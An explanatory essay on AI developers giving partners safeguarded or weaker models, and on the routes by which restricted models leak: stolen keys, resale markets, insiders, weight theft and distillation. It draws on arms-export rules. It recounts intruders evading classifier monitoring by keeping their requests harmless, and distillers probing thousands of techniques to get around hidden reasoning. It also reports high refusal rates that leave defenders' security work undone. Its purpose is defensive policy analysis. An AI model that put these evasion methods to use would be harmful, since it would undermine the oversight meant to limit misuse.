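# Giving partners a weaker AI model when they might leak or lose a stronger one

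## What it means to give a partner a weaker model

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, sells its most capable system under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted, mainly teams that defend computer networks and scientists in the life sciences. According to Anthropic's launch announcement of 9 November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same model. Fable has safeguards that take effect when a request involves risky areas of cybersecurity or biology, and Anthropic relaxes them for Mythos users.

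Fable, the weaker model, is nearly as capable as Mythos for most work but much less useful for breaking into computer systems. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the restricted version, usually gives one benchmark score for both models. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. For a test of rediscovering known software flaws, Anthropic gives only the Mythos score, 89.6%, because Fable's safeguards would interfere. When Anthropic launched the first such pair in June 2026, it reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions never triggered the safeguards. In its tests of offensive hacking, which did not include attempts to bypass the safeguards, they kept Fable from making any progress.

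OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* described both companies as converging on a strategy of selective access.

### What counts as withholding

Capability withholding means deliberately giving a partner a less capable system than the developer's best. The partner can be any outsider, such as an allied government, a customer, a cloud company that hosts the model, a contractor, or a researcher. The weaker system may be the best model with safeguards around it, as Fable is, or a less capable model. Anthropic used the second method with many of its security customers in the summer of 2026. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, vetted defenders could use the company's less capable Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards, and Mythos-class access was to follow.

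A refusal differs from giving a weaker model because the partner gets nothing. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to give Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release, although similar American organisations got it. The headline calls this withholding, but in the stricter sense it was a refusal of one model for one purpose. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a partner that doesn't get the strong model can often still buy the public one, and so ends up with a weaker model anyway.

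A delay keeps the model from everyone for a time. In August 2026 OpenAI postponed its next model, Astra, after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that days later the company offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of a model it already had. While the delay lasted, OpenAI was also withholding a stronger model from these defenders, who got one that reached only the "High" threshold for cyber capability in the company's risk framework.

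Charging more for a better product is ordinary commerce, but a developer is withholding a model if a customer can't get it just by paying more. Anthropic sells a fast mode of both Fable and Mythos that produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. It charges $16 instead of $8 per million tokens (word fragments) that the model reads, and $80 instead of $40 per million that it writes. Paying for fast mode doesn't give a Fable customer access to Mythos, which costs the same as Fable but requires an application.

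Developers still have commercial motives. Axios pointed out that selective access lets both companies sell frightening hacking abilities while keeping them from strangers, at a time when both were considering a stock market listing. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for the first Mythos model. The same policy can serve both safety and revenue, so a developer's stated motive is weak evidence about whether withholding makes sense in a given case. It is easier to check what the developer withholds and from whom.

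### Weights, interfaces and tiers

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines without the developer, who has no way to get the copy back. They can also retrain the model, which may remove any good behaviour the developer trained in, and pass it on to others.

The usual alternative is access through an application programming interface (API). The weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud host controls, and the partner sends requests and receives answers. Letting people use a model through a controlled interface instead of handing over the weights is called structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes it for all of the most capable systems, "with identity, logging, and revocation", so that every use traces back to an accountable party. The proposal rests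 on principle rather than trials, but it identifies the controls a developer gives up by handing over the weights. Partners use Mythos through Anthropic's own service or large cloud providers, so they hold logins and keys rather than weights.

Someone who can log in to a model but has no access to its weights can still reproduce some of its abilities through distillation. They ask the stronger model many questions, record the answers, and train their own model on them. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it had found large-scale attempts to distill Claude and train competing models in authoritarian countries. It worried that the copies could be near the frontier and lack safeguards.

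Fable's main safeguard is a set of safeguard classifiers, separate models that detect risky requests and block them or send them to a weaker model. Because they run on the developer's side, a partner cannot delete them, and the developer can loosen them for one customer and leave them in place for the next. That makes it cheap to run several access tiers, an access tier being a class of recipients who get the same model, safeguards and conditions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the scheme through which security teams apply for Mythos, has three:

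- Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and incident response, and is open to individuals as well as organisations.
- Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission in order to find the holes, with up to 75 users each.
- Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on things like power grids and interbank transfer systems. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

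OpenAI figures reported by Axios show how much access can differ between tiers. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model in the upper tier of OpenAI's defender programme, responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work, while the standard model, GPT-5.6 Sol, responded to 1.5%. Defenders in the lower tier get Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, and that version responded to 2%. A partner in that tier might reasonably have expected more, but removing the guardrails made almost no difference on these requests, which suggests that most refusals come from the model itself.

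Tiers that give defenders better or earlier access to a dangerous capability than everyone else are a form of differential access. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) applies the idea to cybersecurity and describes policies ranging from promoting a capability widely to denying it by default. At the strict end, it suggests that developers might build derived tools with reduced capabilities for broader distribution, which is also capability withholding. It also makes the main argument against withholding too much. Attackers can use openly available models just behind the frontier, steal a better one, or develop their own, and defenders who have nothing comparable become steadily more exposed. This argument is strongest against refusing all defenders. Its strength against giving them a weaker model depends on whether that model can still do the defensive work, and one that refuses 98% of advanced security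 requests leaves some of that work undone.

### Misuse by a partner and loss through a partner

A developer may withhold its best model from a partner because it fears the partner will misuse it. A testing firm might break into systems it has no permission to access, or a government might use a defensive tool against its critics. Remedies for misuse address the partner's intentions and conduct. The developer can check who the partner is and why it wants the model, monitor its requests, and cut off access if it breaks the rules.

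The other worry is that an honest partner will fail to keep the system to itself. The partner, or someone inside it, may leak the system by passing it or access to it to others. An outsider may also take the system or access to it from a partner that meant to protect it, which is called a loss. Either one ends in diversion, an arms-trade term for the use of a transferred system by a person or for a purpose the supplier did not approve.

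The remedies for misuse and loss differ because the threat comes from different people. If the fear is misuse, a partner of proven good faith can have the strongest model. If the fear is loss, the partner's good faith helps very little, because the threat is someone stealing the model from the partner. For example, a well-meaning hospital whose staff share one password is a poor place to keep a hacking tool. Contract terms bind only the hospital, so they would not stop a thief.

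Some protections survive a theft, depending on what the thief took. A thief who steals a login still has to get past the developer's classifiers, and the developer can cancel the login once it notices the theft. If the thief copies the weights, there is no login to cancel and the classifiers on the developer's server no longer apply. The harm is then limited by how capable the stolen model is, which is the strongest reason for giving a weaker model even to a partner that everybody trusts.

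The Fable and Mythos arrangement gives little protection if the weights are stolen. Because the two are one model, a thief who copied Fable's weights would have something very close to Mythos. Safeguards on a server limit what users can get through the interface, but they don't make the weights less capable. A developer that expects to lose weights needs a version whose weights are themselves less capable.

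Anthropic's conditions for security teams address both misuse by a partner and theft of its access, without separating the two. The conditions that address misuse require applicants to show identity documents or business registration, describe their security work, and accept a list of things that no tier allows, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data. Applicants must also attest that they use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and replace their access keys at least every seven days, and the higher tiers also require devices that the organisation controls. These measures make a partner's access harder to steal but do nothing to stop a partner with bad intentions. The higher tiers also require background checks, which address both worries because an employee who would abuse the model may well be the same one who would sell access to it.

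The subject here is leak and loss through a partner that broadly means well. Misuse is still relevant because an insider who leaks a model abuses the trust of both the partner and the developer, a thief generally steals a model in order to misuse it, and a foreign government may have some ministries that are honest allies and others whose honesty is in doubt.

### Who asks for the strongest model

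Allied governments want the stronger model partly to find out what it can do. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos 5 in September 2026. The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026) reported that European regulators wanted to stress-test critical infrastructure with it and to understand how an AI carries out an attack on its own. A deliberately weakened model is of limited use for this, because an agency learns little about the strong model by testing the weak one.

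Governments also want control over where the model runs. The clearest example is from US agencies. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced Mythos 5.2 on a part of Amazon's cloud that is operated by US citizens and suitable for work under American arms export rules. In the announcement, an Amazon director said government security teams had asked for frontier AI "without giving up the controls their missions require". Amazon is a seller describing its buyers, but the wish is plausible, and an allied ministry would share it. That wish is in tension with the developer's interest in keeping the weights under its own supervision.

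Customers mostly want fewer refusals. Axios reported that many defenders had met high refusal rates across the leading models, which means lost work for firms that look for software vulnerabilities. The gains can be large. Booz Allen, a consulting firm that does a lot of government work, told Anthropic that one analyst with an early Mythos model had reviewed eight production systems in twelve days, a job that would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. Security companies also want to build the model into products they sell to their own customers. Anthropic lets approved firms give clients finished work, or offer defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet approve products in which the client can prompt the model. Each further layer of users adds people the developer has never met who could leak access.

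Researchers usually need a model to be very capable in only one field. In June 2026 Anthropic planned to give selected biologists Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cybersecurity ones still in place. Anthropic's own protein designers had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, so the biologists had good reason to want the model's full abilities in biology, but they didn't need it to write exploits. When a partner's needs are that narrow, a developer can withhold a lot without hindering the partner much. It is harder to decide what to withhold from a government that wants to know the worst the model can do.

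### The order of the decision

A developer considering a partner's request should first work out how a model could be leaked or stolen, because a stolen password, a bribed employee and a copied file of weights call for different precautions. It can judge the partner only after doing this, and it should do so both before and after the transfer. In the arms trade, suppliers use end-use monitoring to check that the recipient still holds, protects and properly uses the item. The developer's judgement of the partner affects what form of access it gives, and above all whether any weights leave its control.

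Arms makers have long built export variants, versions of their weapons with some capabilities removed or reduced for foreign buyers. The difficulty in doing this with an AI model is residual capability, which is what the weakened model can still do when a determined user tries to get the most out of it. The developer also has to decide how much to withhold, weighing what the partner loses by having a weaker tool against the harm if the stronger one were leaked or lost.

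The last consideration is timing, which can change all the earlier decisions. Lead time is the time until others can get an equally capable model from another source. As it runs out, the developer has less reason to withhold the stronger model. A government can also take over the decision at any stage, as the US government did in June 2026 with a temporary export order that, in Kelly's account, essentially banned foreign users from both Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

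## How partners leak or lose AI systems

A developer can cut off stolen access to a model but can't recall copied weights. It can also stop supplying answers, but it can't retrieve the ones already saved, and another company can train its own model on enough of them.

### Borrowed and stolen accounts

The simplest way to get unauthorised access to an AI model is to use somebody else's login. An employee may share a password with a friend, or a thief may find an API key, the string of characters that identifies a customer's software to the developer's servers. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) wrote that networks selling unauthorised access to Claude often use keys stolen from legitimate companies and individuals. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quoted a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that attackers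 with AI can now find a forgotten key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years.

A hacker who steals a key gets the model with whatever safeguards apply to that key's account, so a Mythos partner's key is worth more to them than an ordinary customer's.

Developers notice stolen and shared accounts mainly through unusual use. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), advise developers to compare each account's use with its type of subscription, and to watch for new accounts that go straight to maximum use. In their joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, the agencies describe AI companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of programmers.

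These checks work poorly against a thief who uses the account lightly. Anthropic requires security teams to replace their Mythos keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key stops working within a week even if nobody notices the theft. If the developer notices, it can cancel the key. But the thief keeps everything the model has already produced, and a hacker may have wanted only one working exploit.

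### Resale of access

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but a large grey market supplies it there. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, profiled this market for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The market runs on "transfer stations", overseas servers that pass customers' requests on to Anthropic and hide where they came from. Access often costs about 10% of the official price. Sellers advertise openly on sites such as GitHub and Taobao, according to *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* in Tom's Hardware.

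Uren (2026) explained in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* how such prices are possible. Sellers collect free sign-up credits in bulk, split one subscription among several customers, and sell records of their customers' conversations to AI companies. Some charge for a leading model and supply a cheaper one. Other businesses in the chain provide foreign phone numbers, payment services and fake identity documents. When a check requires a live person, agents travel to low-income countries to recruit one.

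A developer can ban any reselling account it identifies, but shutting down the resale market is much harder. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time, some on other companies' cloud platforms. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Resold access is discounted by 70 to 90%, which suggests that bans have not made it scarce, although the price is an imperfect guide because some buyers get a substitute model.

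Some resold access reaches criminals. Anthropic found that the operators of a group of fake dating apps had obtained Claude through Chinese resellers. They used it to play invented people and sent about 2.36 million messages this way in two weeks.

The NCSC linked resale to hacking in a post of 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). Its officials had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. They attributed the attackers' speed and low cost to automated hacking tools combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as quoted in CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). That passage groups resold access with models that anyone can download and gives no count of resold accounts, so it is unclear how many of the attacks depended on resellers. According to Martin, the officials also said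 that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability.

Restricted models are harder to resell in bulk. A reseller needs thousands of interchangeable accounts, but Anthropic's Red Team Access tier allows each vetted organisation up to 75 users. A partner's employee could still sell a single login privately.

### Insiders and contractors

The best-known leak of a restricted model involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and said it would withhold it from general release because of its hacking abilities. It gave access to 11 named partners and about 40 other organisations. A small group of outsiders gained access the same day, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

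Bloomberg first reported the unauthorized access on 21 April. The group used a private channel on the chat service Discord to gather information about unreleased AI models. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates models for Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that the group located Mythos by combining this person's credentials with information from a data breach at another company. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relayed Bloomberg's finding that the group had used the model continuously and still had access, which means the access lasted at least two weeks.

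Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems.

The April reports leave several questions open:

- They do not establish how Anthropic learned of the access, or whether it knew before Bloomberg asked.
- They give no date on which the access ended.
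- Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models, and nobody confirmed or refuted this.
- Other people may have found the same way in.

The group reportedly did no hacking with Mythos. The Next Web attributed the group's interest to curiosity, while SiliconANGLE reported that the group avoided offensive tasks to escape detection. If SiliconANGLE is right, the group had found a weakness in monitoring. Safeguard classifiers screen for dangerous requests, so an intruder who makes only harmless ones looks like any other tester.

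David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner organisations probably had access, and that a leak was bound to happen. This is plausible, since each extra user makes a leak more likely. Lindner also concluded that China must already have broken in, but offered no evidence beyond the ease of this leak. Anthropic wrote in September that it had seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5. That is reassuring about distillation, but doesn't rule out use that is harder to notice.

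The group used the contractor's access, which Anthropic could cancel, and nothing in the coverage suggests that the group copied the weights. A contractor with a copy of the weights could have done lasting damage within hours.

### Copied weights

A model's weights are files that can be copied quickly. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours.

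If someone copies a model's weights from a partner's server and runs them elsewhere, the developer receives none of the thief's requests, so it has to rely on the partner to notice the break-in. This is one reason to set security levels for any machine that holds weights. If the partner misses the break-in, the developer may find out only when the model turns up somewhere else.

Model weights can leak without any reported break-in, as those of Meta's LLaMA did in 2023. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February. It offered the weights for non-commercial research and decided on each application separately. On 3 March, somebody posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous forum, and anyone could download them. Meta replied that it had shared LLaMA for research purposes and that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process".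 It stood by its release strategy and did not identify the leaker in its statement.

Meta then sent takedown notices to websites that hosted the files or helped people download them. The notices could get particular pages removed but had no effect on copies people had already made. Within about a week of the leak, hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. In July 2023 Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

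Mistral, a French AI company, lost a model through a customer. On 28 January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Testers noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral's commercial models. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. Mensch said it was a compressed and watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had built by retraining Llama 2. He suggested that the user might credit Mistral, but did not demand the model's removal.

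The watermark could help Mistral recognise its model but not recover it. The model's age limited the damage much more, because Mistral had already made better models, which the customer did not have. It released its new flagship, Mistral Large, four weeks later. Mistral had not given customers a weaker model in order to protect itself, but the leak did less harm as a result.

Meta and Mistral both learned of their leaks within days because the leakers published the files. An intelligence service would keep stolen files to itself, so these two cases are weak evidence of how long a developer would take to discover a theft that the thief wanted to hide.

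### Deliberate passing on to a third party

A partner may also decide, as an organisation, to share the AI system. A ministry might lend its access to a sister agency, or a company might put the model into a product for customers the developer has not approved. The partner may even believe its contract allows this.

Two Chinese AI companies misused Claude through fraudulent accounts. Neither was an Anthropic partner, but a partner could misuse a genuine account in the same way. Anthropic found that one of the companies, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, had secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and shown them the answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, which would not look suspicious on any single account.

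Some of the relayed requests came from people Anthropic would never have accepted as users. One Moonshot user was analysing surveillance footage of a single person, and Anthropic judged that this user was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. DeepSeek relayed requests in a similar way, including one from an IT operator working with data from an agency linked to the Russian defence ministry. These users had no obvious way of knowing that they were using Claude. Anthropic could stop this by closing the accounts, but it first had to recognise that thousands of them belonged to one operation.

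Passing on saved conversations is harder to detect. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought records of people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic traced these records to apps and routing services that relayed messages between users and Claude, logged them, and sold the logs. A partner with a valid account could do this without making any unusual requests, and the developer would see a busy product with real customers.

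If a partner passes on the weights themselves, the developer has no traffic to examine. It can enforce its contract with the partner, but the third party never signed that contract and may be subject to another country's law. Even if a promise to delete the files is sincere, it is hard to check that it was kept.

### Distillation from outputs

AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation is contested when a company collects answers in bulk from a competitor's model, against the competitor's terms and usually through false accounts.

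In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Later figures are much larger. Anthropic's September report describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts, where published |
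|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of its two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one relay network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day campaign |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

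These total about 190 million exchanges. The periods differ and Anthropic's detection may have improved, so the rise since February overstates the growth in distillation by an unknown amount.

Public exposure did not obviously deter Alibaba. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) reported that Anthropic had complained about Alibaba in a letter to two US senators on 10 June. In the letter, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges from about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, Alibaba collected more than 120 million further exchanges by the end of July. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

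The campaign in the letter averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day, roughly what an ordinary user might make, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to catch. Anthropic found the earlier campaigns by looking across accounts for shared payment methods, coordinated timing and near-identical prompts that arrived tens of thousands of times. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

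Distillers especially want a model's reasoning, the steps it writes out before it answers, because a student model learns more from these than from the answer alone. Anthropic now shows users only a summary of the reasoning. Distillers keep looking for ways around this. One company tested over twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but the company used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

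How much these companies gained is less certain than how much they collected. The three US agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, but they wrongly listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025. Both models came out later that year. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. However, Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls against China, so it has reasons to stress the harm. Published exchange counts can't show what share of a Chinese model's ability came from Claude.

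Zhipu's campaign is the most useful example for a developer deciding what to withhold. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to distill Fable's hacking abilities but gave up after encountering its safeguards. It then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because it judged their safeguards weaker. So safeguards on a strong model can protect a particular ability from distillation, but a company trying to copy that ability can switch to whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards.

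That protection has limits. Anthropic also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges hardly mention either subject, because general reasoning carries over. The agencies add that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Anthropic's own findings seem narrower. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its full September report, includes only one distillation case involving Fable or a Mythos-class model, and mostly describes Moonshot collecting data from Opus.

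Banning the accounts stops further collection. The saved exchanges stay with the taker, as does any model trained on them.

### What the developer can recover

Developers have published few detection times, and the known cases lean towards leaks that somebody announced.

| Route | What the taker ends up with | Time to detection | Can the developer end the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed or stolen account | Use of the model, with that account's safeguards | Short if use is heavy; light use may go unnoticed until the key expires | Yes, by cancelling the login or key |
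| Resold access | Use of the model, or of a cheaper substitute | No published figure; single accounts look ordinary | Only account by account, and sellers open new ones |
| Insider or contractor | Whatever the insider can reach | Unknown for Mythos Preview; the press reported it after two weeks | Yes for access, no for weights |
| Weights stolen from a partner's server | The whole model, free of the developer's controls | Days if the thief publishes them; possibly never if not | No |
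| Deliberate passing on | Access, saved conversations or weights | No published figure; sales of saved conversations leave no unusual traffic | Yes for access, no for conversations or weights |
| Distillation | A new model with some of the original's abilities | Up to seven weeks for the Alibaba activity in the June letter | Further collection yes, the trained model no |

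## Vetting partners and checking on them afterwards

A developer can't recall copied weights or saved answers, so its best chance of preventing a leak or loss comes before it grants access. The US government has long had the same problem with military secrets. It uses the National Disclosure Policy (NDP-1) to decide which foreign governments may receive classified military information, from tactics and training to manufacturing drawings. The policy doesn't bind Anthropic or OpenAI, because commercial AI models aren't classified, but it is a useful example of what a supplier can ask a partner before sharing and what evidence it should accept.

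### The five criteria of NDP-1

The Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992) lists five criteria. An official may release classified information only if the release meets all of them:

- Foreign policy: the release fits US foreign policy and national security objectives towards the recipient. It might, for instance, serve a specific diplomatic or military purpose.
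- Military security: if the secret got out, the damage to the US military position would not be an unreasonable risk.
- Protection: the recipient will protect the information to substantially the same degree as the United States does.
- Benefit: the United States gains at least as much as the information is worth, perhaps by getting other information in return.
- Limitation: the release covers only what its purpose requires. A government that buys a missile may learn how to operate and maintain it without learning how to build it.

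The directive is old, but it is still among the governing rules listed in *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (June 2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

Under the military security criterion, officials assume that the secret gets out and consider the damage "regardless of the intended recipient", so they can refuse even a trusted ally. The protection criterion concerns how likely a loss is, and the directive separates a government's intent to protect the secret from its capability to do so. A government shows its intent partly by signing a general security agreement with the United States. To judge its capability, officials use embassy security assessments, CIA risk assessments, past experience and on-site surveys.

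The National Disclosure Policy Committee, whose members come from the State Department, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, conducts the surveys. Its teams visit the other country and interview its security officials. They examine how the government and its contractors clear their staff, keep track of documents and guard their buildings. The other country's officials make similar visits to the United States.

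NDP-1 also has a classified annex that sets the highest classification of information officials may release to each country in each of eight categories. A country might be eligible for secret material on training but for nothing on weapons production. Within these limits, an authorised official can approve a release without going to the committee, but the five criteria still apply.

A release that exceeds the ceiling or fails a criterion needs an exception, which the committee or the Pentagon's two most senior officials can grant. *Requests for Exception to National Disclosure Policy*, the official template, requires a separate argument for each criterion. It does not accept a bare statement that the recipient cooperates with the United States, and asks for references to high-level policy decisions. An official also cannot argue only that the same government has received secrets before and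 that nobody has seen signs of a leak. This last rule would suit AI models well, because if a thief copied a partner's weights and kept quiet, the developer would see no more sign of a leak than if nothing had been stolen.

For military technology, the request must also cover how easily someone could reverse-engineer the item, whether the recipient has the skill to do it, and whether equivalent technology is available elsewhere. If nobody knows how well the recipient protects secrets, the official must say so. Committee members then have ten working days to respond. If they disagree, the chair proposes a decision, which stands unless a department appeals successfully to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense.

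### How release decisions work and where they stall

About 7,000 foreign military sales a year go through a release review, by the Pentagon's count. Most of these reviews are easy. One official told GAO that more than 70% of cases continue existing sales, such as updates to equipment the partner already has. When a foreign government asks for an item, a disclosure officer in the military department that owns the technology looks for an earlier decision or a standing policy that covers the request, which can take from a few days to a year. Officials estimated that delays at this stage affect fewer than 10% of requests, usually those for a new technology.

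Frontier AI models are always new technology. Anthropic released four Mythos-class models between April and November 2026, so a year-long review of the first would still have been under way when the fourth was released.

If there is no precedent and the military department can't set a policy itself, the request goes to separate specialist groups for stealth technology, secure communications, night vision, satellite positioning and missile technology. A single fighter aircraft may need approval from several of these groups, and any one of them can block the sale. When that happens, officials often try to change the product instead of dropping the deal, for example by fitting a different communications device. A failed review can lead to a weaker product for the partner, as it does with the export variants that arms makers sell.

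GAO found several places where requests get stuck:

- Nobody has authority over the whole process, which officials described as "hydra-headed". One review group can't overrule another.
- The military departments keep separate databases. An Army officer handling a weapon with Navy components may have to ask a Navy colleague what the policy is.
- Some disclosure officers lack the security clearance to learn why a request is late, so they can't explain the delay to the partner.
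- Staff are short. The Navy estimated that it needed 126 more people, and six of ten organisations in a Pentagon survey admitted missing review deadlines. Some officers in the field move on just as they become proficient.

During the war in Ukraine, some reviews that would normally have taken a year were finished in weeks, and a few within hours. Officials worked overtime and put other countries' requests aside to do this, so not every country can get reviews this fast at the same time.

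The Pentagon began reforms in November 2025 and had completed 26 of 33 planned actions by May 2026. Most of GAO's figures on volumes and delays are officials' estimates, which GAO did not independently validate. Those officials also said the process generally works well. They had an interest in saying so, but the high share of routine approvals supports their claim.

The most useful idea for AI developers is what the Pentagon calls an anticipatory policy. Before any country in a particular group asks for a technology, officials work out how they will review it for that group. A developer could do the same for a class of capability, such as finding software flaws without supervision, and apply that policy to each new model that has the capability. The developer would then avoid having to argue about every partner again at each launch.

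### Checks after a transfer

A partner that passes the test may still become careless or change its policy. Since 1996, US law has required a programme of end-use monitoring to give "reasonable assurance" that recipients of American weapons comply with the rules on using, transferring and securing them. The Pentagon monitors sales between governments through a programme called Golden Sentry, and the State Department monitors exports by companies through Blue Lantern. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, the State Department checks buyers before it issues a licence, before shipment and after delivery.

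GAO's *Excess Defense Articles* (2025) describes two levels of monitoring under Golden Sentry. Routine monitoring applies to everything, and American officials in each partner country must observe one item or group of items at least once a quarter. Enhanced monitoring applies to 19 types of sensitive equipment, including certain missiles and night vision devices. Officials first record each of these items by serial number. Every year, they inspect the security of the storage sites and count every such item in the country by sight.

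A recipient also needs written consent from the State Department before it passes a weapon to anyone else, disposes of it or changes its use. If American officials abroad suspect a violation, they report it, and the State Department investigates and decides whether to inform Congress.

Officials complete routine checks more reliably than the yearly count of sensitive items. GAO found that they had generally done the quarterly routine checks in the five partners it looked at (Colombia, Greece, Israel, Morocco and the Philippines). These checks are easy because officials only have to look at one group of items once. The yearly count is much harder, and officials have missed it on a large scale in wartime.

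The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025) reported that the Pentagon had records for only 44% of the items under enhanced monitoring there in November 2024, down from 69% before the war in Gaza (Defense News, 2025). The 44% refers to items that were available for inspection, according to the Dayton Daily News, so weapons that inspectors couldn't reach do not alone explain the low figure. Investigators attributed the gaps to short staffing and wartime conditions.

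In Ukraine, by contrast, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2024) found that the share of sensitive items with overdue inventories fell from 60% in June 2023 to 12% in May 2024, even though the value of those items rose from $1.69 billion to $2.61 billion. The Intercept (2025) attributed the improvement to extra staff and wider monitoring. However, some of it came from Ukraine reporting on its own stocks, which is weaker evidence than a count by an American official.

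When a check is overdue, the supplier no longer knows whether the weapon is missing, so it can't use the partner's record to decide on the next sale.

Checks also achieve little if nobody acts on the results. The Pentagon has flagged more than 150 possible violations since 2019, and the State Department has reported three to Congress, according to Event Frontier. Many of the 150 may have been harmless. But GAO found that the State Department has no guidance on how to report violations, so it can't be sure that it is obeying the law. Pentagon staff abroad told GAO that they used "professional judgment" to decide what to pass on. In 2022 GAO recommended evaluating whether Golden Sentry provides the assurance that the law requires, but the Pentagon and the State Department had not done so by December 2025.

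Counting would be even less useful for AI model weights than for missiles, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place. An inspector who checked every server on the list would still find every model present. The arms control measures that can carry over are the inspection of storage sites, the rule on retransfer and the duty to report a suspected loss.

### What AI developers check

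Anthropic runs two programs for access to Mythos 5.2. Security teams apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers, and biologists apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program. Because the programs are separate, Anthropic can approve a laboratory for biology without also giving it a hacking tool.

The cyber checks cover identity, purpose and security. Approval applies to several current models and to future ones. If approval carries over automatically, a partner that Anthropic vetted for one model will get a stronger one without having its security checked again. US officials can also grant a continuing exception to NDP-1 for a project that lasts many years, but they must review the exception annually.

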